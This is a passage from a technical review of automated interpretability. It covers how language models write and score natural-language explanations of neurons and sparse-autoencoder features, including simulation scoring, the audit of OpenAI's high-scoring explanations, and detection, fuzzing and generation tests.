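OpenAI's format puts each token on its own line, next to its activation. One of the worked examples in Paulo and colleagues' prompt would look like this:

```
and     0
he      0
was     0
over    5
the     6
moon    9
to      0
find    0
```

Paulo and colleagues instead keep the text whole, mark the activating tokens, and list their activations underneath:

```
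and he was <<over the moon>> to find
over 5, the 6, moon 9
```

The column shows the exact activation at every token, including the zeros. But it breaks up phrases, makes the grammar hard to follow, and takes about four times as many tokens as the text alone. Lee and colleagues measured an average prompt of 2,338 tokens in this format. Most of the models they used could then take only about 4,096 tokens, which left little room for more excerpts. The average prompt was 886 tokens with plain text and brackets around the strongly activating tokens.

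Marked text is easier to read, but brackets alone don't show differences in activation strength. If the threshold for marking a token depends on the excerpt, an excerpt with weak activations can look like one with strong activations. Listing the activations underneath, as Paulo and colleagues do, restores most of this information. However, their excerpts are only 32 tokens long, which they acknowledge makes it harder to identify features with complex activation patterns.

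Lee and colleagues compared the formats on random GPT-2 neurons using the simulation score, which is the correlation between a neuron's real activations and those that another model predicts from the explanation. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score was 0.096 for the column, 0.113 for bracketed text, and 0.125 for plain text followed by a list of the strongly activating tokens. With GPT-4, the three averages were between 0.121 and 0.124, and the formats did not differ significantly overall. Five of the researchers also rated explanations without knowing which format had produced them. They strongly preferred the plain text with a list when GPT-3.5 was the explainer, but had no clear preference when it was GPT-4. The main advantage of marked text with a capable explainer is therefore probably its lower cost.

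The choice of explainer can matter more than the format. Neuronpedia has two explanations of one feature in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, both written from the column format. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote about "mixed characters and symbols, possibly indicating an issue with character encoding or decoding". GPT-4o mini wrote "Arabic characters". Tokenizers often split an Arabic letter into two fragments that are meaningless on their own, which may have misled GPT-3.5 Turbo.

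### What a sentence can express

Grammar is the clearest example of what a sentence can describe but a token list can't. Two of the features that Paulo and colleagues explained respond to pronouns. The explainer described one as covering pronouns of every person, "often used as subjects or objects in sentences", and the other as "a pronoun that signals the start of a quotation or dialogue". A token table would probably contain "I", "he" and "we" for both features, and it wouldn't show the pronoun's role in the conversation, which is how they differ.

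A free-form explanation can also name a category. The explainer described another feature as adjectives for a person's expertise, such as "experienced", "skilled", "knowledgeable" and "qualified". A template could list those four words, but readers need the category to infer that "seasoned" might count too.

Some features respond to the same topic in very different wordings. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for transit infrastructure that responds strongly to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. It also reports that some features respond both to an idea and to instances of it, such as discussions of security vulnerabilities and code that contains one, even though the discussion and the code may share few words.

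Exceptions and restrictions are easy to put into a sentence, but the explainer first has to detect them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains an explainer on how strongly features respond to text written from its explanations. The paper gives the example of a feature that fires on "Hates" in film titles, which an existing method had explained as third-person singular verbs. That explanation sounds reasonable because "Hates" is such a verb, but text written to fit it did not activate the feature.

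The same freedom allows explanations that exclude almost nothing. Paulo and colleagues' explainer described one feature in the first layer as "proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which seems to leave out few nouns. A very short explanation can also be unclear. Neuronpedia's entry for a feature in Gemma 2 27B has the explanation "scaling up and down", written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A reader can't tell from this whether the feature responds to the idea of scaling or to particular words. A second explanation, which o4-mini wrote from the column format, mentions words and parts of words for changing size, especially "downsize", "upscale" and their variants. A passage about a company doubling its staff might well fit the first explanation but probably not the second.

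### How the choice of excerpts changes the explanation

An explainer works from only a tiny part of a unit's activations. The general "stop" feature has roughly 12,000 activations, so twenty excerpts with one peak each would show about one in six hundred of them. If those twenty are the strongest, they may make the feature look more consistent than it is.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) measured this for a feature that responds to Arabic script, chosen partly because a program can recognise Arabic script without a language model. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its activation was above 5. An explainer that saw only the top excerpts would write "Arabic script", which would be right for nearly all the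 strong activations but wrong for three-quarters of the weakest.

Templeton and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature's strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. They suggest that the model might use activation strength to represent its confidence that a concept is present, that a feature might respond weakly to related ideas, or that the SAE might have separated the features imperfectly. The explanation might also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations, in which case the weakly activating excerpts are the most important ones to show an explainer.

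How much the weak activations matter depends on what the explanation is for. An explanation of why a feature fired on a particular token needs to cover them, since most activations are well below the peak. But someone who cares about the model's output can often ignore them, because strong activations generally affect the output more. When Bricken and colleagues weighted each token by the strength of its activation, most of the Arabic feature's total activation fell on Arabic script. Templeton and colleagues doubt that very weak activations mean much, and report that setting them to zero can make a feature more specific without making the SAE much less accurate.

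This defence works less well for neurons, which have no clear point at which they are off. In image networks, the highest activations can account for only a small part of a neuron's effect. *Beyond Top Activations* compared ways of describing these neurons and found that recent methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they focused on the inputs that activated a neuron most and produced explanations that were too specific. The best method was the only one designed to explain the whole range of activations.

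Paulo and colleagues tested how the choice of excerpts affects explanations, using more than 500 features. They gave the explainer either the top excerpts or a sample from the whole range, then tested the explanations on passages from all ten strength bands and on passages where the feature was silent. Explanations from the top excerpts were better at ruling out the silent passages but missed more of the passages with weak activations, so they had higher precision but lower recall. Explanations from the wider sample did better on average. A test that used only strong activations would not have shown the lower recall.

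A wide sample may include excerpts that have little to do with the rest, and the explainer sometimes accounts for them with a phrase too broad to be useful. Paulo and colleagues saw this with both random samples and samples that covered every strength band.

Papers from 2026 still vary in which excerpts they give the explaining model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top excerpts and five from each quarter of the activation range, then asks for a single sentence. *DECODE* (2026) uses five from each quarter without a separate top group, and gets explanations from three different models so that readers can see where they disagree. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) still uses only the ten strongest sentences, or fewer when a feature fires too rarely to supply ten. Two explanations of the same feature can differ simply because the excerpts were sampled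 differently, and readers can't tell from an explanation alone which sampling method was used.

### Writing many candidates and keeping one

An explainer can produce very different sentences from nearly the same data. The research lab Transluce used this variation to explain all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the explainer writes many candidates for each neuron, and a program keeps the one with the highest simulation score. Choi and colleagues made the candidates more varied by drawing 10 to 20 of the top excerpts and a different worked example for each prompt.

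One neuron in the last layer shows how much the selection can matter. Its top excerpts include a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a message in Russian and an Italian passage about black holes. The explainer's five candidates were:

| Candidate, in brief | Score |
|---|---|
| Technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
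| Certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "НАБ" | 0.86 |

Any of the first three candidates could easily have been the final explanation if the explainer had written only one. They are guesses at a common subject, but the excerpts are linked only by the letters. The winning candidate is close to a token list, so free text can take the form of a template when that fits best.

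Sampling more candidates brings diminishing returns, so Choi and colleagues also trained the explainer to write better explanations. They collected 50 candidates per neuron from GPT-4o mini for 2,000 neurons, and trained the same model to produce the highest-scoring ones. The trained model scored as well with 50 candidates as the original would have with about 150. It then wrote 25 candidates for each neuron in the full set. Llama neurons can have negative activations, so Choi and colleagues separately explained the excerpts with the most positive and most negative activations. One neuron, for example, responds to the East Coast in one direction and to the Pacific Northwest in the other.

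Finally, Transluce used winning descriptions of 8,000 neurons to train a much smaller explainer, with 8 billion parameters, which scored slightly higher than the trained GPT-4o mini. They have publicly released this explainer and the model that predicts activations for the scoring. The whole database cost about 4.6 cents per neuron, or $46,000 per million. This is far more than the cost of a single pass, but it includes generating and scoring all the candidates.

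On 100 random neurons, the automatic explanations scored 0.61 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert could see the scores and revise, but wrote only about three explanations per neuron, while the explainer had 25 attempts. The scoring model had also been trained on explanations much like those it scored. A larger scoring model without such training gave lower averages of 0.38 for the automatic explanations and 0.34 for the expert's.

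Choosing by score is risky because it favours the sentence that best helps the scoring model predict activations, and Choi and colleagues concede that this model may learn patterns that mean nothing to people. Selection also can't correct for a narrow choice of excerpts. The scores came from 20 of the excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly and 5 random ones, so a candidate that also covered weak activations would have scored little higher. Choi and colleagues sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on these weak activations.

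### Several explanations for one unit

Even the best of 25 sentences is a poor fit for a polysemantic unit if each sentence has to name a single theme. PRISM, which Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, separates the excerpts before the explainer sees them. It has three steps:

1. **Sampling.** A program takes 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% by average activation, which gives more variety than taking only the few strongest.
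2. **Clustering.** A second model turns each excerpt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program sorts the excerpts into five groups with similar numbers.
3. **Describing.** The explainer, Gemini 1.5 Pro, receives the 20 strongest excerpts of each group, with the most active tokens in brackets, and writes one description per group.

PRISM always gives five descriptions of a unit. If the unit has only one role, the descriptions should be nearly the same, so PRISM uses their average similarity to measure how polysemantic the unit is. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL had earlier been labelled "possibly monosemantic", but PRISM's descriptions of it include numbers and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns.

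Kopf and colleagues tested the descriptions by having a model write text to fit each one, then measuring how often this text activated the unit more strongly than ordinary text did, so a score of 0.5 is chance. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions averaged 0.85, while OpenAI's single explanations averaged 0.64. But the average over all five was 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's. Taking the best of five also raises the score even without clustering. When Kopf and colleagues filled the groups with random sentences, the best of the five resulting descriptions still averaged 0.68. Comparing 0.85 with 0.68 is therefore fairer, and it still shows a gain, though a smaller one.

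PRISM helped much less with SAE features. For Gemma 2's features, the best of its five descriptions scored 0.54 on average, slightly below the 0.58 of a method by Gur-Arieh and colleagues that also uses a feature's effect on the output. The average over all five descriptions was 0.43, worse than chance. PRISM's descriptions of these features were also the most alike, so the features may have had few distinct meanings to separate.

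Fixing the number of groups is a limitation, since every unit gets five descriptions whether it has two roles or ten. *NeuronScope* (2026) first breaks the excerpts into smaller segments of meaning, then clusters them with an algorithm that doesn't need the number of groups in advance. For one Llama neuron, the groups included irregular strings of letters and unbroken runs of vowels or consonants inside words. These would be hard to cover in a single sentence without being vague. But clustering can separate only the uses that appear in the excerpts.

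## Simulation scoring: predicting activations from the explanation alone

Choosing the best of 25 candidate explanations for a neuron automatically, as Transluce did, requires a score that can be computed without a human judge. The most common is the simulation score, which William Saunders devised for OpenAI's 2023 paper. A language model called the simulator receives an explanation and some new text, and estimates how strongly the neuron responds to each token without access to its real activations on that text. If the explanation is good, the estimates should rise and fall with the real values.

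The method can score any explanation written as a sentence, and it puts every explanation on the same scale. But a later audit found that many of the highest-scoring explanations were substantially wrong. The main reason seems to be the choice of test text, not the scoring formula.

### From an explanation to a score

OpenAI's procedure has four steps:

1. **Choosing the text.** A program picks ten excerpts of 64 tokens that the explainer has not seen. Five are among the neuron's top-activating excerpts, and five are random.
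2. **Prompting the simulator.** GPT-4 receives some worked examples, the explanation, and an excerpt with one token per line. The word "unknown" stands where each activation would be. The instructions state that activations go from 0 to 10 and that most are 0.
3. **Reading the estimates.** At each "unknown", the program reads the probability that GPT-4 assigns to each number from 0 to 10, and takes the weighted average. If 0 has a probability of 10%, 1 has 70% and 2 has 20%, the predicted activation is 1.1.
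4. **Comparing.** The program pools the tokens of all ten excerpts and computes the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The program reads GPT-4's output probabilities instead of having it write out numbers, so one prompt can cover a whole excerpt. Lee and colleagues had no access to these probabilities for GPT-4, so they used a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator. Scoring the explanations still cost $80 per thousand neurons, compared with about $2.50 for having GPT-3.5 write them from five prompt formats.

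The score is the Pearson correlation. Let a_t be the real activation at token t and s_t the predicted one, with averages ā and s̄ over all the tokens in the test. Then:

r = Σ (a_t − ā)(s_t − s̄) / √( Σ (a_t − ā)² × Σ (s_t − s̄)² )

A score of 1 means the predictions follow the real values in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Halving every prediction would leave the score unchanged, so the simulator's predictions don't need to be in the neuron's actual units.

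Suppose a neuron responds strongly to days of the week and less strongly to words about the internet, but its explanation mentions only days of the week. For the phrase "Join us Friday evening online", the values might be as follows (the example is invented):

| Token | Real activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 0 | 0 |
| us | 0 | 0 |
| Friday | 10 | 8 |
| evening | 0 | 2 |
| online | 6 | 0 |

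The averages are 3.2 and 2. The top of the fraction is (−3.2)(−2) + (−3.2)(−2) + (6.8)(6) + (−3.2)(0) + (2.8)(−2) = 48. The bottom is √(84.8 × 48), or about 63.8, so the correlation is about 0.75.

The correlation looks good even though the explanation missed one of the neuron's two triggers and the simulator gave a small value to "evening", where the neuron did not fire. If any value above zero counts as firing, precision and recall are both 0.5. The correlation is higher because its formula gives most weight to the values furthest from the average, and the simulator predicted the largest one almost correctly.

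A full test has 640 tokens, most of which are easy to predict. If the neuron were inactive on the other 635 and the simulator correctly predicted zero for all of them, the score would rise to 0.83 despite the same two mistakes.

### What the test text leaves out

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give two reasons why OpenAI didn't rely on random excerpts alone. Most neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample may contain too few activations to test an explanation. A polysemantic neuron may also have no simple explanation, and including top-activating excerpts let OpenAI see how well its method would work if someone solved that problem. Scores on the mix of top-activating and random excerpts were higher than on random excerpts alone.

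A high score is therefore mainly evidence about a neuron's strongest responses. OpenAI acknowledged this by writing that, according to GPT-4, an explanation that scores at least 0.8 accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". This is a narrower claim than saying that the explanation accounts for everything the neuron does.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an adaptation for SAE features that narrows the test further. It uses GPT-3.5 as the simulator and requires each of the five random excerpts to contain some variation in the feature's activation. This rule avoids testing on text where the feature never fires, but it also excludes excerpts where the explanation applies and the feature stays inactive, which would show that the explanation is too broad. The procedure also skips any feature with fewer than 20 usable excerpts among 50,000, so the average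 score leaves out the rarest features.

A low score doesn't always mean that the explanation is bad, because the simulator also makes mistakes. OpenAI found that larger simulators did better but still fell short of people, according to Atkinson and Feucht. Transluce's explanations scored much lower without a specially trained simulator. A token table needs no simulator, since its prediction for each token is the number in that token's row. A fair comparison between token tables and GPT-4's sentences therefore has to account for simulator error, which affects only the sentences' scores.

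OpenAI also had a more demanding score, called the ablation score, which depends on the model's output. A program replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones, lets the model continue, and measures how far its predictions for the next token change:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

D(simulated) is the average change in the output when the simulated activations replace the real ones. D(mean) is the average change when the neuron is fixed at its mean activation. Both use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The score is 1 if the replacement doesn't change the output, and 0 if the simulated activations are no better than the mean.

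The ablation score gives little weight to errors that don't affect the output. But it doesn't test whether the explanation describes the neuron's effect, so an explanation that covers only the input could score 1 if it led to perfect predictions. OpenAI considered the ablation score the better standard but found it expensive, and mostly used the correlation, which it judged a reasonable substitute.

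### Results for GPT-2 XL

OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, which has 307,200 neurons (48 layers of 6,400). The average score was only about 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024). The score is a correlation, so its square is the share of the variation in activations that the predictions can account for. That share is about 2% for a score of 0.15 and 64% for a score of 0.8.

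Sources differ on how many explanations reached 0.8. OpenAI reported "over 1,000", which *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* restates as "only 1,000". The later audit, which used OpenAI's published data, counted about 1,700. That count is consistent with "over 1,000" and is still less than 0.6% of the neurons. Lee and colleagues report data that support the higher figure. The 1,000 neurons with the highest scores ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, so others must have scored between 0.8 and 0.83.

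Most of the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons are in the first few layers, with a particularly large number in the second. Scores are lower in later layers, and they fall sharply as the network under study gets larger. OpenAI suggests that later layers may be harder to explain, which may be why larger networks score lower.

OpenAI found most of the best-explained neurons "not very interesting", and found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not explain well. Human explanations also scored poorly, though somewhat better than GPT-4's.

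Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and then revised the explanation using the neuron's activations on them. Scores were also higher with larger explainer models and for networks trained with a different activation function.

A further experiment explained directions instead of single neurons. Leo Gao started with random directions in layer 10, had GPT-4 write and simulate an explanation for each, and then adjusted the direction to correlate better with the simulated activations. After he repeated this several times, the directions' average score was 0.718, while the layer's neurons averaged 0.147. The new directions scored higher than about 98.5% of neurons. The high scores are less surprising because the procedure adjusts each direction to fit its explanation. But they did suggest that the neurons' low scores came partly from using single neurons as the units to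 explain, and not only from poor explanations.

OpenAI acknowledged that a short sentence may be unable to describe a neuron that responds to many things, or to a concept people have no word for. It also acknowledged that the explanations cover only what makes a neuron fire, not how the network produces that response or what it does with it. It warned that even a high-scoring explanation "could do very poorly" on text unlike the test data, because the explanation only describes a correlation.

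### An audit of the best explanations

Jing Huang and colleagues tested this in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8. If the score was a good guide to quality, these should have been among the most accurate.

The first half of the audit tested what makes the neurons fire, using two sets of sentences:

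- **For precision:** GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the explanation covers and wrote a sentence around each one. A program then checked whether the neuron fired on them.
- **For recall:** A program searched a large body of text for words and phrases that activated the neuron. GPT-3.5 then judged whether the explanation covered each of them.

Huang and colleagues checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid. They removed the invalid sentences, along with those where the explanation was too vague to tell whether the sentence fit it, so that unclear wording did not lower an explanation's score.

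On average, precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50, so the neuron did not activate on about a third of the words and phrases its explanation covered, and the explanation missed half of those that did activate it. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.56. Pairing the explanations with randomly chosen neurons gave an F1 of zero, so they were clearly not random, but they were much less accurate than a score of 0.8 or more suggests.

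The F1 scores also had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation scores, so a higher simulation score within this group did not indicate a more accurate explanation. All 300 explanations had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, however, so the score may still separate good explanations from terrible ones.

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. One could object that this cut-off is arbitrary, since neurons have no natural one, and that weak activations may matter little. A higher cut-off might have improved recall by excluding weak activations that the explanation didn't cover. But it could only have lowered precision from 0.64, since fewer of the sentences that fit the explanation would have counted as activating the neuron.

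Many of the errors followed a pattern. One neuron had the explanation "days of the week", but it also fired on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on", and the days that failed to activate it did not follow "on". The explanation had apparently left out the role of the preposition. Another neuron, explained as responding to colour words, fired on "violet" but not on "magenta".

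Another explanation was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as "a minor turning point" and "a major turning point". The neuron responded about equally to both, so it seems to respond to the size of a change, whether small or large. The researchers inspected 100 explanations with recall errors, and at least six left out the opposites of the words they included.

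In most cases, however, the neuron responded to a coherent concept unrelated to the explanation, as one would expect from polysemantic neurons. Precision was higher for explanations about a word's form, such as its spelling, than for other explanations (0.78 compared with 0.62).

Combining neurons didn't help much. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise a concept from the activations of 16 neurons with similar explanations, and it reached an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for 16 random neurons from the same layer.

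### How a wrong explanation gets a high score

The two sets of results are compatible, as Huang and colleagues show with a simple case. If a neuron fires only on "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", half of what the explanation covers is wrong. The simulation score can reveal this error only if "2001" appears in the ten excerpts. The five top excerpts were selected because they activate the neuron, so they would include "2001" only by coincidence, and detecting the error depends mostly on whether "2001" appears in the five random excerpts.

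Let n be the share of excerpts in the whole body of text that contain "2001". One random excerpt lacks the word with probability 1 − n, and five independent excerpts all lack it with probability (1 − n)⁵. The probability that at least one of them contains it is therefore:

1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n, when n is small

If "2001" occurs in one excerpt in a thousand, n is 0.1% and the probability of catching the mistake is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of tests, the mistake doesn't affect the score. By the same formula, a test would need about 3,000 random excerpts to have a 95% chance of catching it.

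Even when the sample does contain the word, the penalty is small. Suppose the neuron fires once in each of the five top excerpts, and the simulator predicts them perfectly but makes one equally strong false prediction in a random excerpt. The correlation falls only from 1 to about 0.91. It drops below 0.8 only when the simulator makes such false predictions in at least three of the five random excerpts.

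The formula would penalize overly broad explanations much more on representative text. When a neuron is either on or off, fires rarely, and the simulator gives yes-or-no predictions, the correlation is close to √(precision × recall). In the earlier text with a hundred occurrences of "stop", the explanation "the word stop" had perfect recall but a precision of 0.1, so it would score about 0.32 over the whole text. In a test with five excerpts that contain "don't stop" and five that probably don't contain "stop", it would score close to 1.

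For this reason, critics describe simulation scoring as biased towards recall. But it measures recall mainly on the strongest activations, which helps explain how explanations with excellent scores could have a recall of only 0.50 in the audit. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. Five random excerpts contain 320 tokens in total, so they have about a 3% chance of including either. If the top excerpts are all about Socrates, an explanation that leaves out Los Angeles will usually score no lower.

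How serious this is depends on what the explanation is for. A mistake that affects one excerpt in a thousand may not matter when summarising what a neuron does on ordinary web text, but predicting whether the neuron will fire on a particular new sentence requires an explanation that is right about unusual cases too. The audit's precision test suits the second purpose because it draws its examples from what the explanation describes, so "2001" makes up half of the test however rare it is in real text.

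### Swapping activations between prompts

The second half of the audit used interchange interventions to test whether the neurons have a causal role in how the model handles the concepts named in their explanations. Suppose GPT-2 XL correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". A researcher runs the model on "The year after 2000 is", records the neuron's activation, and substitutes that value into the run on the 2023 prompt. If the neuron encodes the year and the model uses it, the answer should change to "2001".

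A single neuron is unlikely to have such a large effect, so Huang and colleagues also changed groups of neurons. They chose common concepts, including numbers, verbs, locations and people's names, which together covered about 80,000 of OpenAI's explanations. For each concept, they set up two tasks that GPT-2 XL could do, such as naming the capital of a country or giving the past tense of a verb. They compared three ways of choosing which neurons to change in a layer: by the score of their GPT-4 explanation for the concept, at random, or by how closely their activations followed the relevant words in the test prompts.

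Neurons chosen by GPT-4's explanations had about the same effect as random ones on most tasks. The only exception was numbers, where choosing by explanation still worked far worse than choosing by activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. But 20% of a layer is more than a thousand neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour in the expected way.

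The explanations from OpenAI's method probably did badly in part because many of them named the wrong concept. Their poor results don't prove this, since the method was not meant to describe effects, and a description of what makes a neuron fire can be correct even if the neuron has no visible influence. But choosing neurons by their activations also used only information about what the neurons respond to, and it found neurons with large effects. It did have the advantage of using activations on the test prompts themselves.

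Huang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's explanations can be useful for forming hypotheses but would be risky to rely on for practical decisions. They also doubted that ordinary language suits such explanations, and were more optimistic about formal languages such as programming languages.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI's researchers largely accepted the criticism about precision. Six of the ten people who wrote OpenAI's 2023 paper also worked on the 2024 paper by Gao and colleagues, which concedes that the simulation score "disproportionately depends on recall" and that overly broad explanations can create an illusion of understanding. It adds that the problem gets worse in larger SAEs, because their features are rarer and more specific. When a feature is rare, a broad explanation can wrongly predict activation in more places, but five random excerpts are no more likely to reveal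 these errors.

Using many more excerpts would have solved the problem directly, but it was too expensive with GPT-4 as the simulator. Gao and colleagues instead replaced free text here with their own version of Neuron to Graph, the template based on token patterns. They built each feature's patterns from up to 16 random activations and measured recall on another 16. They could also measure precision, because checking such patterns against large amounts of text takes little compute. One feature's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

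Gao and colleagues also revived the idea behind the ablation score, applying it to all the features of an SAE at once. They replaced the features' real activations with those that the patterns predicted, and measured how much worse GPT-2 small became at predicting text. This test counts both missed and false activations, and gives more weight to recall for features that fire often. The patterns preserved more of the model's performance than knowledge of two-token sequences alone would have. However, the patterns are far less expressive than English, and Gao and colleagues left measuring precision for explanations written in ordinary sentences to future work.

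Transluce was still using the simulation score to select explanations more than a year after the audit. Atkinson and Feucht accept the audit's criticisms but still consider OpenAI's evaluation more principled than MAIA's. MAIA is a later system in which a language model runs its own experiments on image networks. Atkinson and Feucht also see some value in the low simulation scores, because these show how much work remains. EleutherAI repeated the objection that simulation scoring favours recall and developed other tests that use a language model to judge explanations.

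More recently, Zhang and Wang have criticized the scale from 0 to 10 because a single extreme value can push very different activations into the same step. OpenAI's method sets 10 at the unit's maximum activation, so if the maximum is 100 and most activations are between 2 and 9, nearly all of them are rounded to 0 or 1. The correlation uses the real activations without rounding, so the rounding mainly harms what the explainer sees and what the simulator can express. But an extreme value also dominates the correlation, as the largest activation did in the "Friday" example.

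Zhang and Wang propose a ranking test instead. For each question, a language model sees one example each of low, medium and high activation, without the values, and uses the explanation to put them in order. They tried this on 80 artificial features, each with a correct explanation and a wrong one that swapped the strong and medium triggers. The correct explanation scored higher for all 80 features on the ranking test, and for 67 when the task was to predict activations on a stepped scale. It scored higher for at most 22 when the task was only to predict whether the feature fires, because both explanations cover the same inputs.

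This experiment suited the ranking test well because the wrong explanations differed from the correct ones only in the order of strength. Simulation scoring distinguished most of the pairs because it has the advantage of predicting how strongly a unit responds, not just whether it does.

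## Other tests: matching, generated text and steering

Simulation scoring takes a lot of compute because the simulator has to estimate an activation for every token. Some newer tests give the scorer an easier task, such as judging whether a feature fires anywhere in a passage. In a generation test, a model instead writes new text from the explanation, and a program checks whether that text activates the feature. In a steering test, a researcher raises the feature's activation and checks whether the model's output changes as described.

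### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, the scorer receives an explanation and five passages in random order. It outputs 1 for each passage where it predicts the feature will fire, and 0 for the others. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether every marked token fits the explanation. If the explanation is "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", the scorer should accept "we won't `<<stop>>` until dawn" and reject "we won't stop until `<<dawn>>`".

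Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages for each feature. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives about 0.5. For a large SAE on Gemma 2 9B, the median explanation scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while explanations from randomly chosen features scored 0.51 on both. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports both tests as an AUC, the probability that the scorer ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

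Detection catches explanations that pick out the wrong kind of passage, and fuzzing catches those that pick out the wrong tokens. One Gemma feature fires mostly on "is", in sentences such as "This is needed because". Its explanation, roughly "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The scorer could easily match "is" to this explanation when the word was marked. But the explanation was too vague about the context, so without the marks the scorer rejected passages where the feature fired and accepted others where it didn't.

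Fuzzing is close to simulation but easier. One explanation, about web links with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The simulator had to identify which parts of a link activate the feature, while the fuzzing scorer mostly had to tell marked links from other marked text.

Both tests are much cheaper than simulation. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer and 100 passages per feature, Paulo and colleagues estimated a cost of $588 per 100,000 features for detection and $676 for fuzzing. Simulation would cost about $3,600, or $18,700 if the simulator has to write out its estimates token by token. The cheaper tests seem to match human judgment about as well as simulation does. When people rated 81 explanations against passages, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. An even cheaper test, which ranks passages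 by their similarity in meaning to the explanation, reached only 0.32.

### Why the choice of passages matters

Detection can measure precision because it includes passages that don't activate the feature. How well it does so depends on which non-activating passages the researcher chooses. Suppose the explanation for the "don't stop" feature is "the word stop", and one in a thousand non-activating passages contains "stop". The scorer correctly accepts all 100 activating passages. It wrongly accepts, on average, 0.1 of the 100 random non-activating passages, so the expected score is 0.9995. If every non-activating passage contained "stop" after a word other than "don't", the same explanation would score 0.5.

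Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random passages can't show whether a feature fires on a word in general or only in a particular context, because most of their features are active in less than 0.1% of the data. EleutherAI experimented with harder passages taken from features with similar decoder directions, and later work searches for similar text.

Fuzzing can miss the same mistake. In EleutherAI's version, the wrongly marked examples are activating passages with the marks moved to random other tokens. The explanation "the word stop" would get a perfect score, since the correct marks are all on "stop" and the wrong ones are all on other tokens. The group suggested fixing this by replacing the activating tokens with synonyms that don't activate the feature, but did not test the idea.

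EleutherAI reported that scorers accepted correctly marked examples but almost never recognised wrongly marked ones, where the marks were random. Each test had 50 correct and 20 wrong examples, so a scorer that accepted everything would be right 71% of the time. The group therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two kinds of example and gives such a scorer 0.5.

### Text written to fit the explanation

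A generation test uses text written from the explanation, so it doesn't need a supply of difficult passages. EleutherAI had a model write ten examples for each of 300 explanations and counted how many activated the feature. For a significant fraction of the explanations, the examples failed to activate it. The writing model may have caused this, but we would also expect it if the explanations left out necessary context. For example, if a feature activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", text written from the explanation "the word stop" will usually lack that context.

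A generation test can't detect when an explanation is too narrow. If the explanation is "'stop' after 'don't'", every generated example may activate the feature, even though the feature also fires on "stop" after "won't". The test therefore measures something close to precision, and needs a separate test of recall.

Results also depend on the criterion for passing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro write five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. The description passed if the highest activation in each sentence was greater, on average, for the first five. This is lenient for SAE features, which are usually silent on unrelated text, so a single activating sentence can be enough. Suppose a feature that activates only on "don't stop" and "won't stop" is described as "the word stop". If one in ten sentences written from that description contained either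 phrase, the description would pass about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no threshold may be too simple.

### FADE's four measures

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines generated text, existing text and steering in one set of measures. Three of these measures are the clarity, responsiveness and purity scores used in the WeightLens comparison.

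**Clarity** compares text that a model writes from the description with random text from a dataset. Let P be the share of all pairs, one text of each kind, in which the written text activates the unit more strongly. Then:

clarity = |2P − 1|

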